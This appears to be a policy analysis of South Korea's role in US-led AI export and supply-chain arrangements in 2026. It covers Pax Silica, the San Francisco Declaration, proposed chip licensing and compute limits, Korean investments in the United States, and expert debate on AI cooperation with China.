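The US government wants other countries to buy whole AI systems from the United States and its partners instead of from China. The technology deal covers exports of hardware, models, software and applications, and the two governments intend to explore joint export deals "across Asia and beyond", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI exports included in agreements with Japan and Korea*.

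A hospital group in Vietnam might, for example, buy Nvidia processors with SK hynix memory, cloud services from AWS and diagnostic software from a Korean company. Korean suppliers would reach customers they might not find alone. The choice of AI model is awkward because Ha wants Korea to export AI as well as parts. If every package comes with an American model, Korea will mostly be selling more memory.

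The supply side of this policy is Pax Silica, a US-led coalition of more than 20 partners that aims to secure the supply of chips and other technology. Kim Jina presented Korea's chip strategy at its second summit, in Washington in June, according to Prokerala's *S. Korean Vice FM attends Pax Silica Summit*. Free Press Journal's *Pax Silica Summit* reported that India, the United States and 34 other countries endorsed a declaration on AI innovation and supply chains.

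Korea went further on 15 November, when Kim Jina signed the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive AI technology that could give a hostile power a military or intelligence advantage. Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also signed, and several European countries were due to follow, according to iNews24. The signatories still have to set up working groups, which will presumably decide what counts as sensitive.

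Membership in Pax Silica can be unpopular at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes large protests in the Philippines against a huge technology hub planned under the initiative. Korea's part has been less controversial, perhaps because its factories already exist.

### Would Korea need permission for its GPUs?

Korea's place in these programs doesn't guarantee it American chips. *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* (Kim, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department drafted rules in March 2026 that would require a license for almost all AI chip exports worldwide. For transfers of more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's country would have to agree to build AI data centers in the United States. Nvidia's 260,000 GPUs for Korea would exceed that threshold if officials counted the five buyers together. Such a rule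 would make securing GPUs another reason for Korean investment in the United States.

ChangHee Kim, the trade compliance specialist who wrote the paper, is more concerned with who uses the chips. Under present rules, officials mostly check where equipment and technical documents go. But someone can rent a distant cluster and train a powerful model without moving any hardware. ChangHee Kim compares two organizations with the same 100 GPUs, one of which uses them for two days and the other almost daily for six months. The second could do up to 90 times as much computing, though the export paperwork might look identical.

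ChangHee Kim proposes limits on how much computing each user can accumulate, with higher limits for allies. Cloud companies such as AWS would have to do much of the work of applying these limits. AWS already measures its customers' use for billing, but finding out who controls an account and what they are training is harder. Kim acknowledges that the proposal is limited because data and skilled engineers matter as well as computing.

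The immediate problem for SK and AWS in Ulsan is legal uncertainty. A Korean engineer who logs in to an American data center may be exporting technology under one country's law but not the other's. The technology deal's working group could usefully settle cases like this without much money.

### Can Korea afford to build in both countries?

On 30 September, the day the governments announced the Texas plant, AMCHAM and the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry urged Korean companies at a seminar in Seoul to expand in the United States. James Kim said the next stage of the partnership would depend on "how much we build, invest, innovate and grow together", according to Lee (2026), in *AMCHAM, KCCI urge Korean firms to seize US opportunities*. Eight weeks later, Kim backed Ha's plans to build in Korea.

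AMCHAM doesn't have to choose between investment in Korea and investment in the United States, because its members can profit from either. Chey Tae-won, the Korean chamber's chairman, has a harder job because his own group, SK, also has to find the money and the engineers. At the seminar, Senator Todd Young of Indiana cited the example of the plant that SK hynix is building in West Lafayette to package high-bandwidth memory.

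SK hynix's packaging plant in West Lafayette costs about $4 billion (5.3 trillion won), little more than 1 percent of what the company plans to spend in Korea's southwest. The plant also depends on Korean factories, because SK hynix has no memory chip fab in the United States. The more chips the plant packages, the more SK hynix has to make elsewhere, mainly in Korea.

This is the best evidence for the claim that the two kinds of investment support each other. A similar argument applies to the Texas plant, because it will power data centers whose processors use Korean memory. The US government also said it intended to give Korean companies the chance to supply turbines and other equipment to similar projects. But Americans would probably build many of those data centers without Korean money, and Korea needs turbines and engineers for its own power plants.

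| Korean investment in the United States | Size | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired power plant in Texas | $22.3 billion | First $2.4 billion paid, first power due in 2029 |
| Nuclear power plants | Eight reactors, two of Korean design | Framework |
| Alaska gas pipeline and export terminal | $54 billion | Under review |
| SK hynix packaging plant in Indiana | About $4 billion | Under construction, mass production due in late 2029 |
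| Solidigm memory plants in New York | About $45 billion | Canceled |

Lee (2026) reported in *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects* that the energy projects are at very different stages. Even the Texas plant's contract for selling power is not expected to be complete until 2027. Yet in October Trump was telling election rallies that Korea's part in the Alaska project was settled, and threatening to double tariffs if Korea stayed out.

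The government's pledge is a bigger burden than the Indiana investment. A year's payments could reach the maximum of $20 billion, or about 26.5 trillion won, which is more than the 21.3 trillion won for the three megaprojects in the proposed 2027 budget. This comparison somewhat overstates the burden, because Korea should get its American investments back with interest. Korea also agreed to avoid buying the dollars on the currency market as far as possible, and it can ask to delay payments if they threaten the won.

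The two countries compete most clearly for memory fabs. A company that expects to need four new fabs can build them in Gwangju or in America, but it has no reason to build four in each country. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, reported in December that Samsung and SK were again under pressure from Washington to produce in the United States.

SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm had planned two plants in New York to make flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. It canceled them after struggling to get American permission to ship equipment to its factory in Dalian, China. If the export controls were the main reason, Washington lost a $45 billion investment of the kind it wants by trying to keep such equipment out of China.

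### Where does China fit in?

The San Francisco Declaration doesn't settle how far Korea can work with China on AI. The Korea Times put that question to three experts and a National Assembly member on 28 October and published their discussion a week later. They generally favored closer strategic ties with Washington while working with China on consumer AI (Nam, 2026, *Korea urged to engage with both US, China on AI*).

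Kim Sung-han, a former national security adviser, wanted strict limits on a narrow group of technologies, including AI for military use and the most advanced work toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. He thought Korea could work with China on the rest, but that the president's office should consult the White House first so that Korean companies wouldn't violate American export controls.

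Consulting first would protect companies from an expensive surprise. It would also give Washington something close to a veto, because going ahead after the White House has said no is harder than going ahead without asking. Korea could limit that power by agreeing on general categories once instead of asking about each project.

Lim Jong-in, a former presidential cybersecurity adviser, estimated that the United States has 50 percent of the world's capability to develop frontier models, China 40 percent and everyone else 10 percent. His estimate is rough, and he cited no measurements. He added that every country in the last group claims to be number three. If Korea had half of the remaining 10 percent, it would be a clear third but have only a tenth of America's capability. The government's goal of reaching the top three may therefore be easier to achieve than it sounds, and achieving it may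 mean less.

Lim thought American efforts to shut China out of supply chains would help Korean makers of memory, power equipment and energy storage. But he warned that China might retaliate, as it did after Korea agreed in 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile defense system. In that dispute, China restricted group tours to Korea and closed many of the Korean retailer Lotte's stores.

Lee Jun-seok, a member of the National Assembly from the small Reform Party, was more worried about the cost of excluding China. He argued that Chinese models are far cheaper to run. That matters to a parts maker that wants AI to sort thousands of inspection reports a day and doesn't need the best model.

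AWS could probably adapt to any of these policies. It has offered Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen on its cloud since 2025, and it earns money from the computing whichever model a customer picks. If Chinese models were banned, AWS would lose some business in Korea but might gain customers who now rent from Chinese clouds. American model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the most to lose from cheap Chinese AI, and neither was at the roundtable.

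Apple and Qualcomm should be more worried about retaliation. Both do a lot of business in China, and Apple's Korean memory suppliers have large plants there. If Beijing punished Korea by disrupting those plants, phone makers everywhere would pay more for memory. Corning faces a similar risk because Korean screen makers buy its glass.

Kim Sung-han's middle course would create the most paperwork, and some of the seven companies could sell products or services to help with it. Suppose a Korean factory makes parts for both washing machines and American fighter jets. It might use a Chinese model for the washing machines but would have to keep the jet drawings away from it. PTC's software can track which drawings belong to which product, and Palo Alto Networks sells tools that control which AI services employees can reach. UL Solutions would have less to do until the two governments agreed on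 something it could test. The factory could set up these controls only after officials told it which parts and models the limits cover.
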